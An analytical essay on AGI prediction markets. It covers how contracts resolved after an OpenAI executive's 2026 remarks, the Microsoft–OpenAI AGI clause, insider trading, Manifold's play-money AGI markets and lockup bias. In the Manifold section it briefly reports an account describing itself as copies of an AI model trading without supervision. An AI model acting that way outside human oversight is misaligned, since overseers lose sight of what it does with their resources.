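The case for No depends on the verb "announce". A person who announces that a company has created AGI makes that claim on the company's behalf, and Brockman presented his view as personal. He invited his audience to reach their own conclusions. When he had a direct chance to make a formal declaration, he changed the subject to what "AGI" meant. No seems the better reading, though someone could vote Yes in good faith.

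Reporters agreed closely on Brockman's words but differed on whether the claim was his or OpenAI's, so the clause on credible reporting doesn't settle the matter. Fried's headline attributed the welcome to OpenAI, and the headline of Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* described the company as declaring that the AGI era was here. Constantin's headline attributed the claim to Brockman, and Business Standard separated his remarks from the company's position. ClearMarket had already marked the contract down in June for having several sources and no way to resolve a conflict between them.

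Kalshi's OpenAI contract is easier to judge. Its test is "verified from OpenAI," so staff would look for an announcement from the company. The launch materials include many benchmark scores but no claim to have attained AGI. Someone could argue that the briefing was a statement by OpenAI, but Brockman's "personally" weakens that argument too.

The contract on any company announcing AGI has stricter wording but accepts more sources. Kalshi's list includes The Washington Post and Axios, which both reported Brockman's view, so his words are easy to prove. However, the announcement must be official and must explicitly state that the company has achieved AGI. "We're there" means this only when read with the question he was answering, and "Welcome to the AGI era" does not describe an achievement by OpenAI. Neither remark is on the list of excluded phrases, but both fall short of the explicit statement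 the rule requires.

On 6 September, three days after the launch, Huang dropped his earlier qualification and wrote on X, "AGI has arrived," congratulating OpenAI on Astra. The day before, according to The Next Web, the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Neither post should trigger the contract on any company announcing AGI, because the rule requires a company to announce its own achievement and both men credited OpenAI.

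A slightly different Manifold market, on whether OpenAI would "hint at" having AGI by the end of 2025, allowed for "a weak claim to AGI by OpenAI's official actions or statements". Its creator promised in the description to judge the outcome subjectively and not to trade in the market. Brockman's remarks would very probably have counted if the briefing had been held nine months earlier.

### How the markets responded

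As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone proposing, disputing or settling an outcome for any of the three contracts on the basis of the September statements. There is no published price series for the days around the launch, so the size of any jump is unknown.

The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on 7 September, mentioned what "crypto bettors" thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. This suggests the Polymarket contract was still open four days after the briefing. If someone had proposed a Yes resolution on launch day and nobody had challenged it, the contract would have closed within hours. A disputed proposal could still have been under way on 7 September, since two rounds of proposals and a vote can take most of a week.

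If a price from that week does turn up, it will need careful interpretation. The Polymarket contract stood at 12% to 13% in mid-June, and the passage of time alone would have reduced that to about 8% by the start of September. Suppose traders then thought there was a 10% chance that the voters would accept Brockman's remarks. If the voters did not, there would still be an 8% chance of a clearer announcement by the end of the year. The contract would be worth

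0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.172,

or about 17 cents. The price would have more than doubled, although no trader had become more confident that OpenAI would say anything further. Somebody reading it as a forecast would see rising expectations of an AGI announcement, when the rise came entirely from doubt about whether there had already been one.

### The chance of a form of words

Evidence about Astra's abilities matters to these contracts only if it changes what OpenAI says. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it retain its reasoning between moves and 62.7% under the standard conditions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor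 on a broad index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials omitted results from GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. That test is closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter than a puzzle or a mathematics exam is, but none of the three contracts requires a GDPval score.

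The price therefore depends on incentives to use the term "AGI". Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI, and The Next Web gives these ties as a reason for Huang's confidence. OpenAI could gain customers and investors by claiming AGI, but could also attract unwelcome attention from regulators. The end of its contractual trigger removed one consequence of the claim, which may make an announcement easier, but also removed one reason to declare AGI formally.

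The price of a contract on an AGI announcement can fall even as traders become more confident that AGI will arrive. Suppose traders see a 20% chance that OpenAI will have a system they would call AGI by some deadline. They put the chance that the company will announce AGI at 50% if it has such a system and 10% if it does not. The contract is worth 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 18 cents. Then the research goes well, and the 20% chance doubles to 40%. At the same time, OpenAI's executives begin to dismiss the term "AGI", so traders cut the 50% to 20%. The contract is now worth 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 14 cents.

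A newspaper might report that fall as growing doubt about AGI, even though these traders now think AGI is twice as likely as before. Altman's comments in the week of the launch make the example realistic. If OpenAI stops using the term "AGI", the contracts on its announcements will resolve as No, whatever its systems can do.

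## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, and bettors with inside knowledge

Until April 2026, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to care about the term "AGI". Some of Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI ended at AGI, so declaring AGI could shift money and technology from one company to the other. They revised the agreement several times, and each version changed what OpenAI would gain from a declaration.

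### What a declaration was worth

The original licence for "pre-AGI" technology let OpenAI alone decide when AGI had been reached, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

OpenAI's right to declare AGI was probably more useful as a threat in negotiations than it would have been if exercised. In theory, OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI early, because it could then keep its best systems for itself or sell them to Microsoft's competitors. But it still needed money and data centres from Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into the company.

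The $100 billion profit test, reportedly agreed in 2023, made an early declaration harder to defend. It required systems with the *ability* to generate that profit, so OpenAI could in principle have relied on a forecast. It would still have had to persuade Microsoft, and perhaps a court, that its systems could earn that much when the company was earning far less. Because the sum matched the most that the earliest investors could receive, Microsoft would have lost its rights only when OpenAI could plausibly pay it in full. Willison quotes a 2023 parody by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence and says "bye" to its investors as it hands them a cheque for their capped return.

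Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This removed the largest loss Microsoft could have suffered from a declaration of AGI. A declaration could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights. It could also end the revenue share, but only if an independent expert panel verified it.

OpenAI would have gained from a declaration that the panel accepted. The gain would have shrunk with time, because the revenue share and exclusivity were due to last "until AGI or through 2030", as Microsoft told investors the next day, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A verdict in 2027 would have saved OpenAI several years of payments, but one in late 2030 would have saved it almost nothing. Microsoft would have lost less than the full value of the payments, since it owned about 27% of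 OpenAI. Ignoring tax, each dollar OpenAI kept would have added about 27 cents to the value of Microsoft's stake.

If the panel had rejected a declaration of AGI, OpenAI would have gained nothing and been embarrassed. The October terms therefore encouraged a formal declaration backed by strong evidence and discouraged casual claims, which Microsoft's lawyers might have had to treat as the start of the process. For traders in an announcement contract, the first effect makes an announcement more likely and the second makes it less likely.

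On 27 April 2026, the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI will pay a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Neither company now has much to gain or lose from the other if OpenAI declares AGI.

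Siegler concludes that OpenAI can now use "AGI" as a marketing term with no downside. That makes a casual claim more likely than it was under the panel, but raises the chance of a formal declaration by less.

### Does the expert panel survive?

Reports conflict on this point. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says that no independent panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The April announcement mentions neither the panel nor AGI, so the claim has to be checked against the roles that the October text gave to the panel or to a declaration of AGI.

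| Term | October 2025 text | April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends when the panel verifies AGI | Runs through 2030, with a cap, whatever the technology does |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence | Lasts until AGI | Already non-exclusive |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's programming interface through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Lasts until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
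| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Apply until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

The first three rows no longer depend on AGI, so the fourth is the only published role the panel could still have. It covers research methods, meaning confidential techniques for developing models, including models meant only for internal use. These techniques could be valuable to a competitor. Contract terms normally stay in force unless an amendment changes them, so the panel may still formally exist for this purpose until the end of 2030.

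In September, however, Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches. Taken literally, that would mean the research provision is gone too. He was answering a reporter's question at a product launch, though, and neither company has published the full contract.

The published texts therefore show that the panel no longer controls any payments, but not that it has been abolished. Exame's report goes further. Even if the panel survives, its verdict matters much less than it did in October.

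### Prices around the changes

The market price of an OpenAI announcement of AGI barely moved in response to these changes. The range of 11% to 15% that The Information reported in late 2025 came after the October agreement, so it cannot show how the panel affected the price. The companies said in a joint statement of 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). In March, before Jensen Huang's remark, Polymarket's 2026 contract reportedly stood at about 15%.

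Market prices around the April amendment are not good evidence that ending the clause halved the chance of an announcement. The nearest prices before and after it are about 30%, following Huang's remark in March, and 14% on 18 May, but the March figure was a short-lived spike from 15%. The passage of time alone would have reduced a price of 15% to about 12% by 18 May. The actual price was 2 points higher, a difference that a single small order could produce.

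The amendment also gave traders only weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, because it arose from a dispute over cloud services. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract.

Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" 129 days after the amendment. Tech Trenches, which counted the days, reports the order of events without inferring a motive. That caution is right, because OpenAI also had a new flagship model to sell that day, which could explain the remark.

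### When a market depends on a clause

The Manifold market on whether OpenAI would "hint at" AGI could also resolve Yes if OpenAI excluded a system from Microsoft's licence. Two months before the market's deadline, the October agreement extended that licence to models developed after AGI, which almost ruled out such an exclusion. The market's rules had not changed, but traders who had bought Yes because they expected a dispute between the companies now needed OpenAI to hint at AGI instead. The only surviving price is undated, so it cannot show whether traders noticed the agreement's effect.

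A contract on the panel's verdict would have been even more exposed. Suppose a hypothetical contract, written in November 2025, paid $1 if the panel verified AGI by the end of 2030. A trader who saw a 30% chance that the companies would first end the panel's role, and a 20% chance of a favourable verdict if they didn't, would value the contract at 0.70 × 0.20, or 14 cents. After the April amendment it would have been worth almost nothing, even if she had become more optimistic about AGI. A contract on whether the companies would go to court over a declaration would have lost most of its value the same day, because the amendment removed most of what they could have fought over.

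The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, personally negotiated the changes over several weeks. Lawyers and executives on both sides must have known that the clause was under negotiation, while the public had only February's assurance that nothing had changed. Anyone involved could have sold the imaginary contract at 14 cents to people who relied on that assurance.

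The panel's members would have had an even greater advantage, since they would have known the verdict first. The companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. An exchange cannot easily bar panel members from trading if it does not know who they are.

### Who knows before an announcement

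The contracts on an OpenAI announcement have the same weakness. OpenAI can bring about the event by publishing one sentence, and the people who draft, approve or translate that sentence will know about it first. An employee who buys 10,000 Yes contracts at 12 cents the day before pays $1,200 and collects $10,000.

Most of the time, though, insiders would profit from knowing that nothing is planned. An employee who knows that OpenAI's lawyers have forbidden the term "AGI" for the rest of the year can buy No at 88 cents and earn almost 14% by the end of December. Inside knowledge can therefore push the price of Yes down as well as up, and quietly buying No would attract far less suspicion than buying Yes.

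Some remarks give insiders little advantage. If an executive improvises, nobody knows beforehand what they will say. Even someone who knew what Brockman would say in September would have had to guess whether Polymarket's voters would accept it.

OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information to bet on Polymarket and similar venues, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not identify the employee or the trades. A spokesperson said that its policies forbid using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". As quoted, the rule does not ban all betting on OpenAI by employees. An employee could say that she bet on public information, and a manager would struggle to prove otherwise.

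Gizmodo reports that the financial data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions held by 60 cryptocurrency wallets as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* adds that 13 new wallets staked $309,486 before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. That is about four times the total traded in Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract up to mid-June.

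These patterns do not prove insider trading. If 1,000 strangers each open a wallet and make one bet at 10 cents, about 100 will win by luck and look well informed afterwards. Thirteen new wallets staking an average of almost $24,000 on one launch are harder to explain by chance, but they could still belong to outsiders who had spotted a public clue, or to one confident gambler with many accounts.

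### What the rules forbid

The US CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and manipulation in the markets the agency oversees. The CFTC has applied it to people who traded on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. An OpenAI employee who bet on an announcement that was still secret would fit that description.

The law is less clear when a company bets on its own plans. Commodity law has always allowed businesses to trade on what they know about themselves. An airline, for example, can buy fuel contracts based on its unpublished flight schedule. OpenAI would not breach anyone's confidence by buying Yes before its own announcement, but the CFTC might call the trade manipulation. US law also requires a regulated exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", which is a hard standard to meet when one company can produce the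 event at will.

In a case unrelated to AI, Kalshi found that a user who had traded about $4,000 on videos by the YouTube star MrBeast, with near-perfect success, worked for MrBeast's company and probably had inside information. Kalshi suspended him for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). MrBeast's company then fired him. The fine was five times the amount he had traded, which should deter other small bettors if they expect Kalshi to catch them.

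Polymarket traders can also face charges for using inside information. US authorities have charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million there, according to headlines collected by FeedBagel. The alleged misuse involved internal search data, not an AI release.

### Should insiders be welcome?

Some defenders of prediction markets would rather let insiders trade. They argue that the price is meant to give the public new information, and that banning insiders, who know the most, keeps the best information out of it. If an employee's purchases raised the price from 12 to 60 cents two days before an announcement, everyone watching would learn of it early.

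But every dollar an insider wins comes from another trader. Suppose a market maker thinks there is a 12% chance of an announcement. One in ten of the traders she meets secretly knows the outcome, and the other nine are as likely to buy as to sell. If an announcement is coming, 55% of those who approach her will want Yes, made up of the 10% who know and half of the remaining 90%. If it is not coming, only 45% will. To break even on her sales of Yes, she must therefore charge

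0.12 × 0.55 / (0.12 × 0.55 + 0.88 × 0.45) = 0.143,

or 14.3 cents. The same reasoning limits what she can pay for Yes to 10.0 cents. If three in ten traders know the outcome, she has to charge 20.2 cents and can pay only 6.8, so the spread grows from about 4 cents to 13. An outsider who puts the chance at 18% would buy in the first market but not in the second. His opinion drops out of the price, although he may have thought harder about AI than anyone at OpenAI's press office.

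Which effect is larger depends on when insiders learn something useful. They may know the date of a product launch next week, and their bets can quickly make the price more accurate. But in a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030, nobody at the company yet knows what it will say in 2029. Staff who draft announcements can improve the price only in the last few days, when a forecast is least useful, while the fear of betting against them can discourage outsiders for much longer.

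The case for allowing bets based on inside knowledge is stronger for researchers inside the laboratories. They may know months before the public how quickly a new system is improving, which is useful for long-range forecasts. But a contract on an announcement would reward this knowledge poorly, because a researcher could be right about the system and still lose her stake if the company avoided the word "AGI".

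## Play-money markets on Manifold

On Manifold, people can bet on AGI itself rather than on an AI company's wording, and users have opened dozens of AGI markets. Manifold's chief executive, Stephen Grugett, told investors in March 2025 that a significant fraction of active users came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All users bet in mana, the site's play money, so prices depend partly on how much they care about winning it.

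### What mana is worth

Manifold dates from December 2021, according to *Manifold (prediction market)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. A new account comes with Ṁ1,000 in mana, Manifold's play money, and users have also bought mana with dollars. They could not sell it back, but for some years they could donate it, and Manifold sent $1 to charity for every Ṁ100 donated. By spring 2024 users had spent about $130,000 on mana, while Manifold expected to pay charities more than $500,000, with most of the money coming from a grant, according to Manifold's *Why pivot*.

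Manifold then decided to offer cash prizes, which meant treating all outstanding mana as a debt. To shrink the debt, it announced that from May 2024 a dollar would cost Ṁ1,000 instead of Ṁ100. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (Thunberg, 2024) urged people to donate their mana before the rate changed. Manifold denied that the change was a devaluation, partly because users could first donate all their mana at the old rate.

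That argument works for mana in an account, but not for mana tied up in a long bet. Suppose a trader had spent Ṁ700 on No contracts that would pay Ṁ1,000 if AGI did not arrive before 2030, and meant to donate her winnings. Her stake was worth $7 to a charity when she placed it, but at the new rate her winnings would be worth $1. To avoid this, she would have had to sell her contracts before May.

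In September 2024 Manifold added a second currency, sweepcash, which winners could redeem for $1 each, minus a 5% fee. Traders used it in separate markets that ran alongside some of the mana markets. The cash prizes had been the justification for cutting mana's value, but Manifold ended the scheme on 28 March 2025. Grugett wrote that fewer people than hoped had used sweepcash, that a second currency confused them, and that looser US regulation now favoured competitors like Kalshi.

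Since then, traders who bet correctly have gained more mana to bet with and a better record. Grugett also planned a job board for technology and finance firms, which might eventually give a good record some value to employers.

### A yearly series, a Turing test and a poll

A user called RemNi created 25 markets on whether AGI will arrive before each year from 2024 to 2048. They all define AGI as a system that can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, as a person can, and can "learn quickly, and learn from experience". Someone must also publicly announce the system before the deadline, so an AGI kept secret by a laboratory would not count.

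On 10 April 2025, Manifold's prices ranged from 5% for AGI before 2026 to 90% for AGI before 2048, according to *Will we get AGI before 2026?* They passed 50% at "before 2029". The prices were consistent with each other except that "before 2039" stood at 78%, slightly below "before 2038" at 79%.

Manifold's *AGI When?* has attracted about 1,100 traders. It resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that can pass a demanding Turing test. In a Turing test, judges question people and computers by text and try to tell them apart. In this version, the judges must do their best to expose the AI, and the human participants to prove they are human. The description refers traders to two outside versions of the test and says its own criteria are still a draft.

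In April 2025 a trader posted a study in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Others replied that those conversations lasted five minutes, while this market was about interviews of two hours or more with expert judges. One trader doubted that anybody had planned a suitable test. Another thought that Long Bets, a site for public wagers, would organise one in 2029, but that no company would train an AI to lie well enough to pass.

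The year at the top of the page is also easy to misread. It is the average of the possible years, weighted by their probabilities, with 2049 standing for "2049 or later". One trader noticed that the page showed 2031 although the chances for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%. The median was therefore 2029 or earlier, and the small chance of a very late date had made the average later. The Information reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI before or after 2036. If it took that year from this market, it may have mistaken the average for the median.

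A third approach leaves the definition to voters. The creator of Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* promised to run a poll each January on whether AGI had existed in the previous year. The market resolves to the first year for which more than half the respondents say yes. This avoids arguments about tests and would record what people come to mean by "AGI", but the rules do not stop traders from voting in the poll that decides their bets.

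In April 2025 another user, noting that the market's creator was on a break from the site, made the poll for 2024 himself. By December 2025 the market had only six traders and a total volume of Ṁ533. Those figures and all the prices, including 9% for 2026 and 6% for 2027, were the same the following April, although a poll about 2025 had come due in the meantime.

### The series that lost its creator

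RemNi never settled on a test for the yearly series. When a user asked how the market would track AGI, RemNi replied in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* that no clear set of criteria "really clicks with me yet" and promised to stay close to the general consensus. Anyone who bought Yes was therefore betting on RemNi's future judgment as well as on AI progress.

In mid-March 2025 a moderator, dreev, told traders that RemNi had deleted the account. dreev suggested that the series copy the Turing test in "AGI When?". Many traders objected. One had bet in the series because it did not use a Turing test. Others said a Turing test would leave out the requirement to learn from experience, or would be passed a year or two late because the big laboratories train their models not to deceive people.

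A few traders favoured cancelling the markets and refunding everyone, which would have avoided the choice. Another replied that the site gets worse if people can lose their profits years after making them. People also argued about who should decide. On Manifold, dreev disclosed that he was betting heavily on No in these markets. He described an "ironic bias" towards the Turing test. He expected an AI to pass it sooner, so choosing it would protect him from accusations of favouring his own bets. One trader wanted moderators without positions to take over and consult traders in every market in the series.

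For almost eight months, anyone buying Yes was also guessing which test the moderators would choose. On 2 November 2025 a moderator called Stralor added a rule that makes another market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, the baseline for the series. If that market resolves No for a given year and every earlier one, the matching market in the series also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

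A Yes resolution therefore has to meet two conditions, while only a No resolution has a clear rule. If a trader sees a 20% chance that the baseline market will recognise AGI by a certain year, and an 80% chance that the moderators will then agree that RemNi's definition has also been met, she should value Yes at 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%.

dreev runs the baseline market, and its test is unfinished. It relies on the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do a remote employee's job at least as well as a person. An earlier version, Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*, also required passing a long Turing test, but dreev dropped that condition after complaints. He later proposed using a DeepMind paper's levels of AGI, without choosing between "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso". He also bets in the market, though he has promised to explain his reasoning and hand over the final decision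 if necessary. At least two users said they would not trade there because of such problems. An undated copy of the market shows 40 traders and a volume of about Ṁ7,200, yet it determines how much larger markets resolve. One of these, the 2027 market, had 309 traders and a volume of Ṁ230,000 by May 2026.

The table gives the prices before and after the November edit.

| AGI before | 10 April 2025 | September to November 2025 | 2026 |
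|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 1.1% (1 November) | – |
| 2027 | 19% | 6% (13 September) | 5% (22 February), 3% (9 May) |
| 2028 | 34% | 14% (4 November) | 15% (9 May) |
| 2029 | 52% | – | 24% (7 February), 29% (18 April) |

Most of the fall in the 2027 market came before the edit. The passage of time alone would have reduced the probability from 19% in April to about 15% by 13 September, but Manifold showed 6%. When someone asked in the comments why the price had dropped, one user pointed to fading excitement after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Another guessed that traders had realised that RemNi was gone and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative".

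Both explanations are plausible, but the first probably matters more. The expected year in "AGI When?", a market that had not lost its creator, moved from 2031 on 8 April 2025 to 2034 on 18 May, according to Manifold. The best evidence for the second is that in March, at about the time dreev told traders about the deleted account, bets of Ṁ4,000 and Ṁ1,250 on No each pushed the 2026 market down to 5%, from 10% and 9% respectively. But those bettors may simply have been pessimistic about AI.

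The edit had almost no visible effect on prices. The 2027 market was at 6% in September, and the passage of time alone would have lowered it to 4% by 22 February and 3% by 9 May, very close to the actual prices. The 2028 market stood at 14% two days after the edit and, according to Manifold, at 15% six months later. Traders may already have expected a strict reading of the rules, or few of them may have read the edited version.

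### Why there are so many AGI markets

Every definition of AGI has critics, and anyone on Manifold who dislikes a market's test can create another market. One user copied Metaculus's four-part test, which includes assembling a model Ferrari, into *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In April 2026 that market had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036. Another user created *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* to bet on whether the system that passes this test will really be AGI. Seven traders put the chance that the test is too weak at 76%, and the creator will resolve the market by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

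Other creators let a named person decide the outcome. *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* resolves according to the judgment of Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted such workers. A commenter pointed out that he has some incentive to confirm his own prediction, and asked traders how much their forecasts would change if the market's creator decided instead.

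Small differences in wording can move a deadline by a year. In Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a trader asked whether "by" meant "before". It did, so AGI in July 2027 would make "by 2027" resolve No. Other markets have contradictory rules. Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* resolves Yes if AGI is announced after 31 December 2027 and No if nobody has announced it by that date, so a first announcement in 2028 would meet both conditions. Four traders had priced it at 60%.

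When two such markets disagree, the cost of closing the gap can help explain why. Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* stood at 50% on 9 May 2026, three weeks after Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* showed 29%. The newer 2030 market has a deadline one year later, and in April 2025 that extra year added 13 points in RemNi's series. This suggests a price of about 42%, or perhaps less, because the 2030 market lists several conditions that a single system must meet. But only ten people had traded in it, for a total of Ṁ291. If the Ṁ100 shown on its page is the trading pool, a trader could lower the price to 40% for about Ṁ22 under Manifold's pricing formula. If 40% was correct, the trader could expect to gain only Ṁ2 by 2030. Such a small reward is enough to explain why the gap remains, whether or not the wording also matters.

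A gap between two busy markets is more informative. On 9 May 2026 the expected year in "AGI When?" was 2046. RemNi's series then gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving in 2026 and a further 12% in 2027, and the April price added 14% for 2028. Even if all the remaining 71% went to "2049 or later", the average would be

2049 − (0.03 × 23 + 0.12 × 22 + 0.14 × 21) = 2042.7.

The two markets implied different dates for the same event. A difference between the tests could explain this, since a trader who expects AGI in 2028 may also believe that nobody will ever run a proper Turing test.

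But the difference in wording cannot easily explain the timing. Two copies of the "AGI When?" page from early March 2026 show expected years of 2036 and 2038 on Manifold, with the same test as in May. The displayed volume was Ṁ1.1 million in both months, so less than about Ṁ100,000 can have been traded in between. A few large bets probably moved the average by eight years or more, unless the page was showing an error. The wording may have a real effect, but thin trading seems to have exaggerated it.

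### Small stakes and public arguments

The amounts traded are tiny in dollar terms. The Ṁ230,000 traded in the 2027 market would have been worth $2,300 at the old rate and $230 at the rate set in 2024. A researcher at an AI company who knows something valuable therefore has little incentive to correct the market price, and strong reasons to keep quiet.

Low stakes also let people ignore the rules. A user called Haiku wrote in dreev's market that he always disregards the Turing-test part of any AGI question, because he cares more about "accurate vibes than fake internet points". A trader with $10,000 at risk would have a strong financial reason not to do this. If many users share Haiku's attitude, prices in "AGI When?" partly reflect opinions about AGI in general and depend too little on the details of the test.

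Manifold can host 25 AGI markets running to 2048 because a market costs little to open and doesn't need to make money. Market creators can also revise a test in response to objections, but anyone who has already bet then holds a different contract from the one they bought.

The comments may be more useful than the prices because they show which parts of a definition traders find hardest to judge, who has a conflict of interest, and sometimes why traders placed their bets. In February 2026, an account called CalibratedGhosts commented in the 2027 market, introducing itself as three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that trade on Manifold without supervision. It argued that AGI before 2027 was unlikely because systems like itself lose their working memory and cannot learn from mistakes without written notes.

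## The cost of tying up money for years

A trader who buys a contract that pays out if AGI arrives before 2031 may have to leave her money in it for years, and the interest she gives up can exceed the profit she expects. She may therefore decide not to trade even when she is sure the price is wrong.

### The no-trade band

Suppose she can earn a return of *r* a year elsewhere and the contract pays out after *T* years. A dollar that arrives then is worth

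*D* = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*T*

today, because *D* invested now would grow to $1. With a return of 4.5% and a five-year wait, *D* is about 80 cents.

If she puts the chance of the event at *p*, a Yes contract has an expected payout of *p* dollars, worth *pD* today, so she should buy Yes only below that price. A No contract has an expected payout of 1 − *p*, worth (1 − *p*)*D*. It costs $1 minus the price of Yes, so No is a good buy only when Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − *p*)*D*. Between those two prices she gains by buying neither. The width of this no-trade band is

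1 − (1 − *p*)*D* − *pD* = 1 − *D*,

whatever she believes about AGI.

If a trader thinks the chance is 30%, she has no reason to trade at prices between about 24% and 44%, even with no spread or fees. A site could display 25% or 43% and she would not correct it. At the same 4.5% return, this band is about 4 points wide for a one-year contract and 36 points wide for a ten-year one.

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) use the price to work out which traders stay away. At a Yes price of *q*, traders stay out if their probability lies between 1 − (1 − *q*)/*D* and *q*/*D*, where *D* is the present value of a dollar paid at settlement. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2031 stood at 62% on 28 March 2026. If the stake earned no interest, anyone with a 4.5% alternative who put the chance between 53% and 76% should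 have stayed out. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement by the end of 2026 stood at 14% on 18 May, where the range was only about 11.6% to 14.4%. Lockup can badly distort contracts that run into the 2030s, but it matters little when only months remain.

### Why unlikely events stay overpriced

If Yes sells for 3 cents in a market on whether anyone will announce AGI before some deadline, a trader who is certain that nobody will can buy No for 97 cents. She earns 3 cents when it pays out, a return of about 3.1%. A savings account at 4.5% pays more even if the deadline is only a year away, and if it is five years away, her return falls to 0.6% a year.

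If she could earn 4.5% a year elsewhere, she would start buying No only when Yes rose above 4.3 cents in a one-year market, or 19.8 cents in a five-year one. A five-year contract could therefore trade at 15 cents even if most people watching it thought the event was impossible. That would take only a few enthusiasts buying Yes and a similarly small number of people willing to buy No and wait for the payout.

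Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, attributes the direction of the bias to how much money each side has to put up. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If Yes is 2 cents too cheap, at 18 cents, a buyer expects to gain 11%. If Yes is 2 cents too expensive, at 22 cents, a buyer of No pays 78 cents and expects to gain less than 3%. Traders therefore correct low prices more readily than high ones, and unlikely events end up overpriced. Above 50%, No is the cheaper side, so likely events end up underpriced, and lockup pushes prices towards 50% in both cases.

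This distortion fades as the deadline approaches, because traders' money will be tied up for less time. The price of an overpriced Yes can therefore drift down for years without anyone changing their mind. On a chart, this drift is hard to distinguish from a loss of confidence in AGI, or from the ordinary fall in a dated contract as time runs out.

### Yes can pay early, but No cannot

The calculation so far assumes that both sides wait until the deadline, but a Yes contract, unlike a No contract, can pay out earlier. If a company announces AGI in 2027, the holder of a Yes contract for 2030 collects in 2027.

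To allow for this, we can replace *D* on the Yes side with its average over the dates when the event might happen. If the trader in the five-year example thinks AGI is equally likely to come on any date before the deadline, the average value of a dollar is about 90 cents instead of 80, and she will pay up to 27 cents for Yes instead of 24. If she thinks it will come in about a year or not at all, she will pay up to 29 cents. She still buys No only when Yes costs more than 44 cents.

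Early payment makes Yes more attractive without helping No, which tends to raise the price of Yes. Below 50%, this adds to the bias that Antweiler describes. Above 50%, the two effects oppose each other, because buying No ties up less money but still pays later. For a contract at 62%, it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### What a believer in AGI gives up

A return of 4.5% is a reasonable figure for someone whose alternative is a savings account, but Page and Clemen point out that skilled traders can do better. A trader who makes 2% on each of five bets a year earns more than 10%, and she loses that income if her money is tied up in a long contract.

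People who expect AGI soon may have an alternative with an even higher return, because they can buy shares in AI companies. Suppose one of them sees a 60% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030, thinks the announcement would probably come in about three years, and expects AI shares to return 25% a year. A Yes contract is worth 0.60/1.25³ to her, or 31 cents. Solflare's undated copy of that Kalshi contract shows 44%, which is 16 points below her estimate, but she still expects to earn more from the shares. If her alternative were a 4.5% savings account, she would pay up to 53 cents for the contract.

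Sceptics who expect ordinary returns from AI shares don't have this reason to avoid betting No. They keep trading while the most confident believers, including some who know the technology best, stay out, which lowers the price. Early payment raises it, so adding a fixed correction for lockup to every AGI price would not work.

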